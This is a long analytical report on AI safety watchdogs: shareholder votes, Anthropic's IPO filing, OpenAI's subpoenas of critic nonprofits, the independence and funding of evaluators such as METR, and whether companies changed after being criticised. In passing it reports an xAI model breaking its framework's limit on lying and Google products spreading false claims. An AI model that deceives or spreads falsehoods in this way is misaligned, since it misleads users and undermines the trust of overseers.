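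This method gives the highest possible figures for support among other shareholders, although the analysis describes it as conservative. If the owners of some ten-vote shares didn't vote, or voted for a proposal, support among everyone else must have been lower. Even on these figures, no AI proposal at Alphabet would have won a majority. Microsoft has no controlling founder, and its shareholders still rejected a similar proposal on AI data by more than six to one. Founders' control lets Alphabet and Meta safely ignore their other shareholders, but it isn't the main reason AI proposals lose.

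The same analysis credits one proposal with getting Alphabet to act before the vote. The filers wanted the audit committee to take formal responsibility for AI, and Alphabet pointed to a Risk and Compliance Committee it had created in October 2025. This credit seems misplaced, because the October changes look more like a reason for the proposal than a response to it. SHARE, the Canadian shareholder group behind the proposal, complained that Alphabet had removed human rights oversight from the audit committee that same month, leaving no committee clearly responsible for it.

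Shareholders may soon find it harder to get a vote on their proposals. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, used to advise companies that asked whether they could leave a proposal off the ballot, but it stopped reviewing these requests for the 2026 season. Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals in 2025, and four still reached the ballot. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven, and none of them reached the ballot.

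In September the SEC went further and proposed abolishing the federal rule on when companies must include shareholder proposals. It argues in *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) that the rule exceeds the agency's powers, and would leave the matter to state law and each company's governing documents. Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholders' proposal rights through 2027 (Holloway, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*, 2026). If the rule disappeared, watchdogs that hope to work through shareholders would depend much more on such agreements.

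### Whether investors use watchdogs' reports

No investor is clearly known to have sold shares, changed a vote or filed a proposal because of an AI watchdog's report. Investors don't usually explain their decisions in public, so some may have done so.

The closest example is the misinformation proposal at Alphabet. Its supporting statement, in a document from the investor coalition ICCR, cites NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. NewsGuard had found that Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro advanced false claims every time testers prompted it to. Open MIC's *AI and Misinformation* (2026) describes other research cited in the proposal, including a finding that Google's AI search summaries spread false claims nearly 17% of the time.

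This shows that investors will use an outside tester's results when the results bear on a company's legal or commercial risks. But NewsGuard was testing a product, not checking whether a company had kept a promise. A finding that Google read its safety framework too narrowly would be harder to turn into a proposal, because the filer would also have to explain what it could cost shareholders.

### What Anthropic told investors

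A company that offers shares to the public must describe the risks in a prospectus, and buyers can sue if the prospectus misleads them. This makes it useful to watchdogs, who otherwise rely mostly on blog posts and policies that a company can rewrite at any time. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the SEC on 26 October.

Anthropic warned in its S-1 that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Few companies have given potential shareholders such a warning. But a risk factor describes what might go wrong without committing the company to any way of preventing it. Lawyers include such warnings partly to protect the company from lawsuits.

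Two commentators criticised the emphasis of Anthropic's IPO filing. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else, and argued that AI needs a second kind of prospectus. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI closely, found only brief mentions of existential risk. He thought Anthropic was trying to sound like a normal company and was playing down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

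Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic will let evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will take the other steps in the "Pacing the Frontier" measures only if the whole industry does. This fits the company's February decision to drop its pause pledge. He also reads the core business plan as using AI to build better AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. An investor who takes this seriously would not expect the company to slow down alone.

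Outside shareholders also couldn't easily make Anthropic slow down. According to Mowshowitz, its founders will largely run the company through a special class of share. Together with employees, they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to protect its public mission. Investors may have more influence when the company needs new money. It had $131 billion on hand but had committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. If revenue doesn't cover the difference, Anthropic will have to raise the rest, which would be a good time for investors to ask about safety.

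### Customers and the Cognition campaign

Customers can cancel a subscription or switch suppliers. A business or government with a large contract has more influence than an ordinary user, and has staff who can read a safety report. When discussing its first campaign, the Midas Project argued that a company that sells to institutions can be more vulnerable to pressure because it has fewer customers and each is worth more.

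That campaign, in June 2024, targeted Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin. Cognition was less than a year old but already valued at $2 billion. The Midas Project had emailed the company to ask about risk assessment and received no reply. It then publicly demanded that Cognition release a safety policy based on tests for dangerous behaviour, as most leading AI companies had done or promised to do.

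Supporters could sign a petition, share the campaign on social media, or visit an online "action hub" for tasks such as emailing and calling particular people. The launch post did not ask anyone to stop using Devin, so the campaign threatened Cognition's reputation directly but its sales only indirectly.

The Midas Project said it would keep campaigning against Cognition until it won, but there is no good evidence that it succeeded. METR's count of companies with safety frameworks in December 2025, eighteen months later, did not include Cognition. METR concentrates on developers of the most powerful models, so Cognition may have published something outside its scope. But if Cognition had adopted the sort of policy the campaign wanted, a watchdog would have had good reason to publicise it.

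Readers objected at the launch that a company selling to businesses has little to fear from the public, and the outcome fits that objection. Most people had never used Devin, so they could not boycott it, and the engineering managers who bought it had no particular reason to sign a petition.

### Whether buyers use safety ratings

Watchdogs publish grades that a purchasing department could easily use, and eWeek has recommended that business customers use them. But no business or government is publicly known to have chosen or dropped an AI supplier because of a watchdog's grade. Companies rarely publish their reasons for buying software, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that it never happens. Without such cases, though, watchdogs can't point to lost sales when they ask a company to improve.

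Government buyers can also press AI companies to loosen their safety limits. Nolan lists the Pentagon among the risks in Anthropic's prospectus. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Whatever the legal merits, other suppliers will have noticed that a very large customer punished a company for insisting on limits.

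Ordinary users have organised on a larger scale, though over politics. QuitGPT, a campaign to cancel ChatGPT subscriptions, said in June 2026 that 700,000 people had pledged to leave. Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026) links the campaign to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump, and another $25 million to Leading the Future. The count is the organisers' own, and people can pledge without cancelling, so the number who cancelled could be far smaller. Even so, a missing risk assessment seems unlikely to draw as many pledges.

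### OpenAI's staff and the second $25 million

Employees probably have the most immediate influence. An AI company can't easily replace its best researchers, and its competitors would be eager to hire them. Staff also see things that outsiders can't, and they can embarrass the company by leaking them. Watchdogs have no access to a company's internal discussions, but they can reach employees through the news and social media, and a well-documented finding gives a worried employee something to bring to colleagues.

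The best documented case concerns Greg Brockman's donations to the super PAC Leading the Future. The group had said that he and his wife, Anna, would give it $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. It received the first $25 million. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, reports that the group expected the rest in the first quarter of 2026 but did not receive it in that quarter or the next.

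OpenAI employees criticised the donation as an attempt by the company's leaders to block AI regulation. On 1 June the company published its statement that no outside political group spoke for it. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, showed staff a preview that day. Ten days later, Brockman told staff in an internal Slack message that he felt "terrible" about how the super PAC kept reflecting on OpenAI. It had become "so much of a distraction for people here", he wrote, and he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time".

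Outsiders learned of this only on 30 September, when the New York Times reported the message. Some accounts therefore date the decision to the autumn, although Brockman had told staff in June.

In July a group of employees pledged a total of more than $200,000 to a competing super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance. The pledge was less than 1% of what Brockman had already given, so it mattered mainly as a public sign of disagreement. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that OpenAI workers' political donations were more like those of Anthropic's staff than those of their own leaders.

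### How much the staff's objections explain

Lovely's headline credits employees with forcing Brockman to back down, and Brockman's message to staff partly supports that. He apologised for the effect on them and said he had no plans to give more. A donor who had simply lost interest would have had little reason to send such a message.

But the reversal could have other explanations. Brockman said in a May interview that he did not agree with all of the group's spending decisions. He may also have been worried about customers, given QuitGPT, or about OpenAI's relations with politicians whom the super PAC was attacking. The Guardrails Alliance attributed the reversal to pressure from inside and outside the company, though as a rival it has an interest in believing that pressure works.

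The second donation was already late by the end of March, before OpenAI's statement and before Model Republic published its investigation of The Wire by Acutus in April. Brockman may have been having doubts by then, or may just have been slow to pay. Staff objections could have led him to decide against a donation he already doubted or had put off, which would be a smaller achievement than changing the mind of someone who fully intended to give.

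The watchdogs deserve even less of the credit. They exposed anonymous accounts run by a contractor for the super PAC's sister group, which became a public embarrassment at about the time Brockman wrote to staff and probably made the donation harder to defend. But he mentions no particular investigation in the quoted parts of his message, and employees had objected to the donation itself as an attempt to block regulation. The watchdogs probably helped, but nobody has shown that the outcome depended on them.

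Leading the Future did not depend on Brockman either, as it had taken $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The super PAC lost a large donation and OpenAI suffered some embarrassment, but the episode changed no safety commitment.

Employees at other companies have had less success. Microsoft workers had warned since 2024 about the Israeli military's use of the company's technology, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice. Microsoft fired four who took part in protests in 2025. It reviewed the matter only after journalists had reported the misuse, and later found that the Israeli military had used its cloud to store mass surveillance data. Investor Advocates for Social Justice has an interest in presenting Microsoft badly, but the firings suggest that a company with a very large workforce can lose a few protesters without much harm. The researchers who build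 OpenAI's best models have much more leverage over their employer.

### Public concern and public knowledge

Members of the public can vote, complain to legislators and damage a company's reputation, which can hurt it in other negotiations. Watchdogs reach them mainly through open letters and the press.

Open letters are a good way to show that a worry is widespread. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter made a six-month pause a common topic of conversation, but no leading developer paused. Of the heads of companies in the institute's index, only one signed its 2025 statement against superintelligence. In both cases the institute was asking the whole industry to stop something. When a watchdog publishes a finding, it is usually asking one company to do what it has already promised, which is a much smaller request but takes longer to explain.

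Most Americans are already worried about AI. An AP-NORC poll published in October, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), found that 64% of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought development was too slow. A September Quinnipiac poll, discussed in Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026), found that 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

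These figures measure concern about AI in general. They don't show that respondents had heard of a safety framework, let alone that they knew xAI had exceeded its own limit on lying or that Anthropic had dropped its pause pledge. Probably few had. Pollsters could find out by describing a few real broken promises and a few invented ones, then asking people which they recognised.

The difference matters because general concern affects every company alike. If people distrust the whole industry, a company gets little credit for keeping an expensive promise and loses little by breaking one. General concern can still help to pass a law, since a legislator only needs to know that voters want one. But people can reward the more careful companies only if they can tell which ones they are. The AI Safety Index's letter grades may be crude, but a voter or customer can remember that one company got a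 C+ and another an F.

Press coverage of particular findings has mostly appeared in outlets that specialists read. The Information reported xAI's breach, Fortune reported the first allegation against OpenAI under SB 53, and Axios covered the index. These outlets' readers include many investors, executives, AI employees and congressional staff. A watchdog with a complicated finding may gain more from reaching a few thousand of them than from a brief item on the evening news.

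## How companies push back, and how independent the watchdogs are

AI companies usually ignore a watchdog, decline to comment or dispute its reading of a policy. But in 2025 OpenAI used a lawsuit to demand its critics' private documents.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started its competitor xAI, sued OpenAI and challenged its restructuring. Parties to an American lawsuit can issue subpoenas, which are legal demands for evidence, to people and organisations outside the case. OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* lists Encode, the Future of Life Institute, the San Francisco Foundation, the campaign group Ekō and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST)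 among them. The Midas Project and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI) also received subpoenas.

*OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that OpenAI served two subpoenas on Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, in early August 2025, one addressed to Encode and one to him personally. Calvin later wrote that a sheriff's deputy had knocked on his door as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that deputies often serve legal papers as a second job and that this one had phoned ahead.

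Kwon also published the nine requests to Encode, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *OpenAI #15*. Six of them centred on Musk, his associates and attempts to buy OpenAI. For example, OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk had helped to found Encode or given it money. Two of the six also covered contacts with Meta, its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, and the Future of Life Institute. The remaining three went well beyond Musk. OpenAI demanded:

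- documents identifying everyone who had funded Encode, with the amount and date of each contribution
- all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance or structure, or any change to it
- all documents and communications about SB 53 or its potential effect on OpenAI

California's legislature was still debating SB 53, and Encode was one of its sponsors. The last request would therefore have let OpenAI see a critic's private discussions with legislators about a bill to regulate OpenAI.

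OpenAI said it was looking for hidden coordination. Encode had filed an amicus brief, an outsider's argument to the court, supporting part of Musk's case. Kwon wrote that a safety group siding with Musk "raises legitimate questions about what is going on", and that OpenAI wanted to know whether competitors were behind it. That was a reasonable question, and OpenAI's counterclaims accusing Musk of harassment also gave it a right to relevant evidence from third parties. This justifies questions about Musk, but it is hard to see how it justifies demanding everything Encode had written about a California bill.

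Kwon replied that "all documents" is standard language, which the lawyers on each side then negotiate down. Lawyers do often ask for more than they expect to get. But Calvin says OpenAI never replied to Encode's written objection, whereas Kwon says the two sides' lawyers had civil exchanges. Without the correspondence, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI ever offered to narrow the request.

The subpoena to the Midas Project is harder to defend, because the Midas Project had not filed a brief. Neither had Ekō or LASST, according to Michael Page, a former litigator and former OpenAI employee. Page, who had worked with several of the recipients on a letter opposing the restructuring, thought their real common feature was that they had campaigned against it. Kwon described the Midas Project as one of several "suddenly newly formed" groups that had joined in after Musk sued. But it had started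 in June 2024 with a campaign against Cognition, which had no part in the dispute, and this suggests it was not secretly set up to help Musk.

### What OpenAI got

Calvin denied that Musk had funded Encode, spoken to it or been behind SB 53. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* quotes Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project as writing that if OpenAI had only asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish".

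OpenAI seems to have got very little from Encode. According to Kwon, Calvin's lawyer said some of the documents didn't exist and refused to respond to other requests. Kwon complained in October 2025 that most of OpenAI's questions were still unanswered, but said the period for gathering evidence had closed. He offered no evidence of a link to Musk.

No judge is known to have ruled on whether the requests to the nonprofits were lawful. But Calvin says a magistrate judge criticised how OpenAI gathered evidence for the Musk case more generally, which gives his complaint some support.

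### What the subpoenas cost

Encode had three full-time staff, and Calvin called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life. Page described the requests as "an effective tax on criticism", because even a group with nothing to hide has to pay a lawyer to respond.

Johnston, then the Midas Project's only employee, said that insurers had refused to cover the organisation because of news coverage of the dispute. An organisation that publishes allegations about very large companies needs insurance against lawsuits. Johnston suggested that making a group uninsurable could restrict its speech as effectively as intimidation would. There is no evidence that OpenAI intended or foresaw this, and the account of the insurers' reasons comes from Johnston.

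Company pushback may harm watchdogs' sources most. In an interview quoted by Futurism, Johnston said OpenAI had demanded to know about every former employee and congressional office he had spoken to. A former employee bound by a confidentiality agreement might well stay silent after reading about that demand, even if OpenAI never got the names.

OpenAI also drew public criticism from Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment. He wrote that "this doesn't seem great", and that saying so was possibly a risk to his whole career. He warned the company against becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one", though he thought it had a legitimate interest in shaping AI laws and agreed that Musk was "out to get us".

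People outside the company disagreed about how unusual its conduct was. The journalist Timothy Lee said he had covered such cases for 20 years and had never heard of a company behaving like this. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, thought Lee's description of the tactics as "scorched-earth" was extremely hyperbolic. Lee also suggested a less dramatic explanation, that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and not supervised them closely. This is quite plausible for the original requests, but it doesn't explain why Kwon kept defending them after they became public.

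The targets of the subpoenas kept speaking out. SB 53 became law, and the Midas Project later accused OpenAI twice of breaking it. But a group with less determined staff might have given up without anyone hearing about it.

### Grants to critics

Companies can also give their critics money. In December 2025 the OpenAI Foundation announced $40.5 million in unrestricted grants to more than 200 nonprofits, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). PICO California, a network of faith and community groups, received $450,000 although it belongs to EyesOnOpenAI, the coalition that has challenged OpenAI's restructuring. PICO's director said the grant came with no unusual limits on advocacy and that the network would stay in the coalition.

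That counts against the idea that OpenAI was buying silence. Some observers still called a separate $2 million programme of research on AI's harms "grantwashing", fearing that small grants would give researchers a conflict of interest. The worry is reasonable, because a grantee hoping for a second grant may drop a criticism without telling anyone.

### Who funds the watchdogs

It is reasonable for OpenAI to ask who funds its critics, though it chose a bad way to do so. Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI lawyer quoted by The Decoder, said the company wanted to know whether the groups' backers "hold direct equity stakes in competitors". A donor who owns part of Anthropic could gain from a report that damages OpenAI, even if the report's author never considers the donor's stake.

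American nonprofits don't have to name their donors publicly, so outsiders depend heavily on what the groups choose to disclose. The publishers of the OpenAI Files said they had received no funding from OpenAI's competitors, but they didn't rule out funding from those competitors' investors. An Anthropic investor could have paid for the whole project without making that statement false, though there is no sign that one did.

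According to press reports at the time, the Tech Oversight Project started with money from the Omidyar Network, the philanthropy of eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar, and from the Economic Security Project. The Economic Security Project also campaigns on AI, and its California affiliate sponsored SB 53 alongside Encode. Several organisations that criticise OpenAI are therefore less separate than they appear.

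Kwon said Encode had not fully disclosed its funding. Page replied that Encode's brief included funding information. Both could be right, since a statement about who paid for a brief need not list everyone who funds the organisation.

SaferAI, the French group that rates safety frameworks, has its clearest stake in policy. Its director, Henry Papadatos, told Axios in September that companies' transparency depends on their goodwill and that this isn't sufficient. Low grades for voluntary frameworks support that view. But Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who carried out SaferAI's assessment, worked from published frameworks and stated criteria, so a reader who suspects SaferAI of harshness can check its grading against a company's framework.

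Two third-party evaluators are better examples of good disclosure. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* states that in 2025 the organisation got 32% of its revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations, and nothing from the companies themselves. Transluce also promises to label any evaluation that a company has paid for. METR refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It names many of its donors, but its public list gives no amounts.

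METR's rule removes a conflict of interest that Transluce only discloses. But readers can judge the size of the conflict from Transluce's percentages, which they couldn't do from a list of names. A watchdog could easily publish both names and percentages, along with any large stakes in AI companies that its main donors are known to hold.

Transluce wrote its policy to fit AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. The standard requires evaluators to publish a conflict-of-interest policy and follow it. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard has large gaps. He writes that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Watchdogs that write their own rules could start by closing these gaps. The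 donor gap matters most to them, because a watchdog's donors have more influence over it than any AI company does.

### The Future of Life Institute as grader and campaigner

The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies and also campaigns for governments to restrict them. Its donors and founders further complicate its independence. Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the institute, led Anthropic's first large funding round, also in 2021.

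The grades offer little evidence that these people influenced them. Musk's xAI got an F in the latest AI Safety Index. Anthropic came first, as one would expect if Tallinn's investment mattered, but it also did well in the Midas Project's Seoul tracker and the study of the White House commitments. Buterin's gift probably makes the institute more independent, since an organisation with that much money can risk annoying its other donors. Readers should still know about Tallinn's investment when they look at Anthropic's grade.

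The institute was also in a legal dispute with a company it was grading. OpenAI subpoenaed it in 2025, a few months before it published the December edition of the index. In October, one of that edition's eight reviewers, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, publicly called OpenAI's justification for the Encode subpoena "ridiculous" and said that using Musk as a pretext to question all its critics' motives was "dishonest". Many people with no stake in the dispute agreed with him. The panel then gave OpenAI a C+, the same letter grade as Anthropic, so there is no sign of retaliation. But an accounting firm in a similar dispute with a client would at least have to consider stepping aside.

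Campaigning gives the institute a reason to judge companies harshly, because its case for regulation is stronger if voluntary efforts fail. One test for such bias is whether the institute ever reports improvement, as it did in July 2026, when Meta's score rose. The institute could easily remove some of the remaining doubt by dropping the indicator on its own superintelligence statement.

### The attacks on METR

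In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier AI company give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. He named METR as an example and compared the arrangement to the supervisors that governments place inside banks. Critics attacked METR within days.

Some criticism has focused on personal ties. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face intrusion is married to Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. An Anthropic employee had also just left for METR. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended, and METR has said it takes no money from frontier AI companies. Others in the field told Curi that AI research has always been a small community, and that people who have worked at the leading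 companies are well suited to testing their models.

The field's small size explains why these ties exist, but it doesn't make them harmless. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw.

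Gyges makes four further objections:

- METR accepts free tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models, and these could be worth millions of dollars.
- It received $10 million through a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, and the programme's money came from Coefficient Giving, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic.
- It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.
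- Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes.

The last two points are the strongest, because they would hold even if METR's staff had never met anyone from Anthropic. The point about tokens is weaker. METR says it uses them for evaluations, research and engineering, and it could hardly test a model without running it. But free tokens also save METR money, and Anthropic could withdraw them. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the RAND money would end up at METR, but admits to having no proof.

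Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei.

Bass (2026) took the financial argument much further. By his calculation, Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, held more than $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock, up from $500 million early in 2025. Because Good Ventures funds many of the organisations around METR, he concluded that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll". Even if his figures are right, this doesn't follow, because Anthropic doesn't decide what Good Ventures does with its money.

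A more modest version of the claim holds up, because some funders of AI safety work, including supporters METR lists, will be richer if Anthropic does well. They have this financial interest even if they never say anything to METR. Eric Schmidt, whose philanthropy Schmidt Sciences has given to METR, invested in Anthropic in 2021, and so did Tallinn, the main funder behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

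Bass also argues that evaluators benefit from public fear of AI because it brings them money and power. Combined with his first claim, this makes his theory almost impossible to test, since anything METR said about Anthropic could be explained as protecting its donors' shares if it reassured the public, or as advertising its own services if it alarmed them.

Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) attacked METR on different grounds. It placed METR in a "partisan class of ostensibly neutral experts", compared those experts to the people who had worked on online disinformation, and objected that METR's chief executive had argued for open borders. Her views on immigration are irrelevant to whether METR can measure what a model can do.

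METR's published work is better evidence. In a May 2026 review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) found that a staff survey Anthropic relied on provided "little evidence" about the overall level of risk. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. An evaluator that wanted only to please Anthropic would probably not have published this. But the review doesn't show that METR would be equally blunt about a finding that could stop a major release, when the pressure would be far greater.

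### Which criticisms apply to watchdogs

The objections about access don't apply to watchdogs. The Midas Project has never worked inside Anthropic, so the company has no such access to take away, and a watchdog that reads public documents doesn't need free tokens.

The objections about watchdogs' donors and personal ties have merit. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, describes many evaluators as part of one ecosystem that grew with funding from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. He writes that the same few people keep appearing on different boards. Watchdogs are also connected to each other. For example, Encode's founder sits on the Future of Life Institute's grading panel. When several connected organisations criticise a company, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent ones.

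The record is mixed, but it mostly counts against the claim that the watchdogs serve Anthropic's investors. The Midas Project criticised Anthropic's old safety policy, and its publication later criticised the company for dropping the pause pledge. But there is no equivalent of the OpenAI Files for Anthropic. OpenAI's restructuring and the dismissal of its chief executive are enough to explain that difference, though a suspicious reader could attribute it to money.

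Bias is also less dangerous when anyone can check the finding. When AI Lab Watch reported that xAI had exceeded its own limit on lying, readers could confirm it from two xAI documents, so it made no difference who had paid for the work. Funding matters more for judgements such as letter grades, and most for the choice of which companies to investigate, because readers never see which investigations a watchdog decided not to start.

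### How watchdogs correct mistakes

Watchdogs also make mistakes, some of which can be found without inside information. Model Republic misreported an xAI figure, and the Future of Life Institute printed a survey answer in the wrong company's column.

Wang and colleagues published every scoring decision on the White House commitments, so a company that thinks it deserved a point can identify the decision it disputes. The Future of Life Institute's survey lets companies supply missing facts, but it doesn't let them challenge their grades before publication.

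Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic saw the review before publication and suggested changes. They made minor changes to the wording and method, but none to their conclusions. Watchdogs could copy this practice by sending companies their drafts and telling readers about any changes made in response.

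A company with as many lawyers as OpenAI could use the delay before publication to threaten a lawsuit, and a small group without insurance might drop a true claim. A short deadline and an invitation to correct only factual errors would reduce this risk. Watchdogs should also date and explain any later change to a published finding, because they criticise companies for rewriting safety policies quietly.

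### Access or distance

Anthropic had more power over that review than a company should have over its evaluator. Jurkovic and colleagues disclose that the company could have redacted any part of the text or vetoed publication, although it did neither.

The terms have since improved. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results. It also said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally.

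For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR used this access to examine how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which no watchdog could have determined from public documents. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other AI developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

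Readers of such a report have to trust METR's judgement, so its friendships and funding matter more than a watchdog's would. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but wrote *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) in a personal capacity. She argues that the science of measuring whether people could lose control of AI is still too young for outsiders to rely on an expert's unexplained verdict.

Paying the evaluator directly makes the problem worse. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the AI company. When it announced the arrangement, Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better. With pooled funding, no single company could punish a harsh evaluator by cutting its budget, though each could still refuse it access.

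Companies can't veto a watchdog's reports or threaten to withdraw access, but the watchdog may not know that the most important evidence exists. Watchdogs and evaluators can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. METR's table of redactions gives a watchdog a list of things to ask Anthropic about. A watchdog can also complain publicly about vetoes and redactions, which is harder for an evaluator that hopes to be invited back.

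## Whether AI companies have changed their behaviour under watchdog pressure

If an AI company changes something after a watchdog criticises it, the criticism may not be the reason. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, meaning what the company would have done if the watchdog had not acted, but four kinds of evidence help:

- Timing. A change that comes days after the criticism is more likely to be a response than one that comes a year later, and a change that began before the criticism can't be a response at all.
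- The company's stated reason. Companies seldom credit their critics, so silence proves little, but an admission is good evidence.
- What other companies did. If companies that nobody criticised made the same change at the same time, something else probably caused it.
- Rival causes, such as new laws, safety incidents, competition and pressure from employees.

Watchdogs will tend to look more successful at changing companies' documents than their conduct, because publishing a policy costs little and everyone can see it. Testing a model more thoroughly or holding it back is expensive, and outsiders often can't tell whether a company has done it.

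OpenAI's reversal on non-disparagement agreements is clearer evidence of a company yielding to pressure than any of the watchdog cases below, but the pressure came from a former employee and the press. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left the company in 2024 without signing an agreement, which put about $2 million of his shares at risk. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), that was 85% of his family's net worth. The terms became public in May, and OpenAI soon released most former staff from them. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says that the company backed down in the face of media coverage and that the law had offered little protection. The cause is hard to doubt because the change came quickly and undid what people had complained about.

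### Safety frameworks and the Seoul deadline

Sixteen companies promised in Seoul in May 2024 to publish a safety framework before the next summit. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had one. By the deadline in February 2025, ten of the sixteen had published one, though xAI's was only a draft. Meta published its framework just before the deadline, which suggests that the date mattered.

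Companies that made no such promise provide a rough comparison. All twelve companies on METR's December 2025 list of published frameworks had joined the Seoul commitments. Alibaba and DeepSeek had not joined, and neither had a framework in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). This doesn't prove that signing led companies to write frameworks, because those that already planned to write one had less reason to refuse to sign. But seven new frameworks in under nine months is a lot, and the pledge was probably a major reason for them.

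The British and South Korean governments deserve most of the credit for the safety policies that AI companies published after the 2024 Seoul summit, because they obtained the companies' pledge to publish them. Outside researchers at METR also contributed by proposing such policies in 2023. The Midas Project released its Seoul Tracker only when the deadline arrived, so its grades can't have caused companies to meet it, although some may have expected someone to check.

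The tracker's grades are a better test of what criticism alone can do. Six of the original signatories got an F. Ten months later, METR's list still included ten of the original signatories, so none of the six had produced a framework that METR counted. A failing grade seems to have had little effect on companies that had already decided to miss a deadline set by governments.

xAI's case is less clear. The Midas Project announced in May 2025 that the company had missed its own deadline for replacing the draft, and xAI published the final version on 20 August, more than three months later. The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI had taken effect on 2 August, and xAI had signed part of the accompanying code of practice. A delay of eighteen days after a new law fits better than a delay of 102 days after a complaint. The complaint may still have reminded xAI's staff that people were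 waiting.

Laws have probably been the main influence on frameworks since then. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Google also added harmful manipulation to the dangers its framework covers. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that this matches a risk named in the EU code. The wording does match, although one of them helped to write the code and so has some interest in seeing its influence.

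None of this shows that companies now build or release models differently. Six days after publishing its new framework, xAI released a model that broke the framework's limit on lying.

### Google and the late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a system card. Journalists and policy researchers pointed this out in early April, and some argued that Google was breaking promises it had made to the White House and at the Seoul summit. Google replied that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available.

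Google published a short card in mid-April. Critics called it sparse and noted that it didn't mention Google's own Frontier Safety Framework. Google published a longer version at the end of the month.

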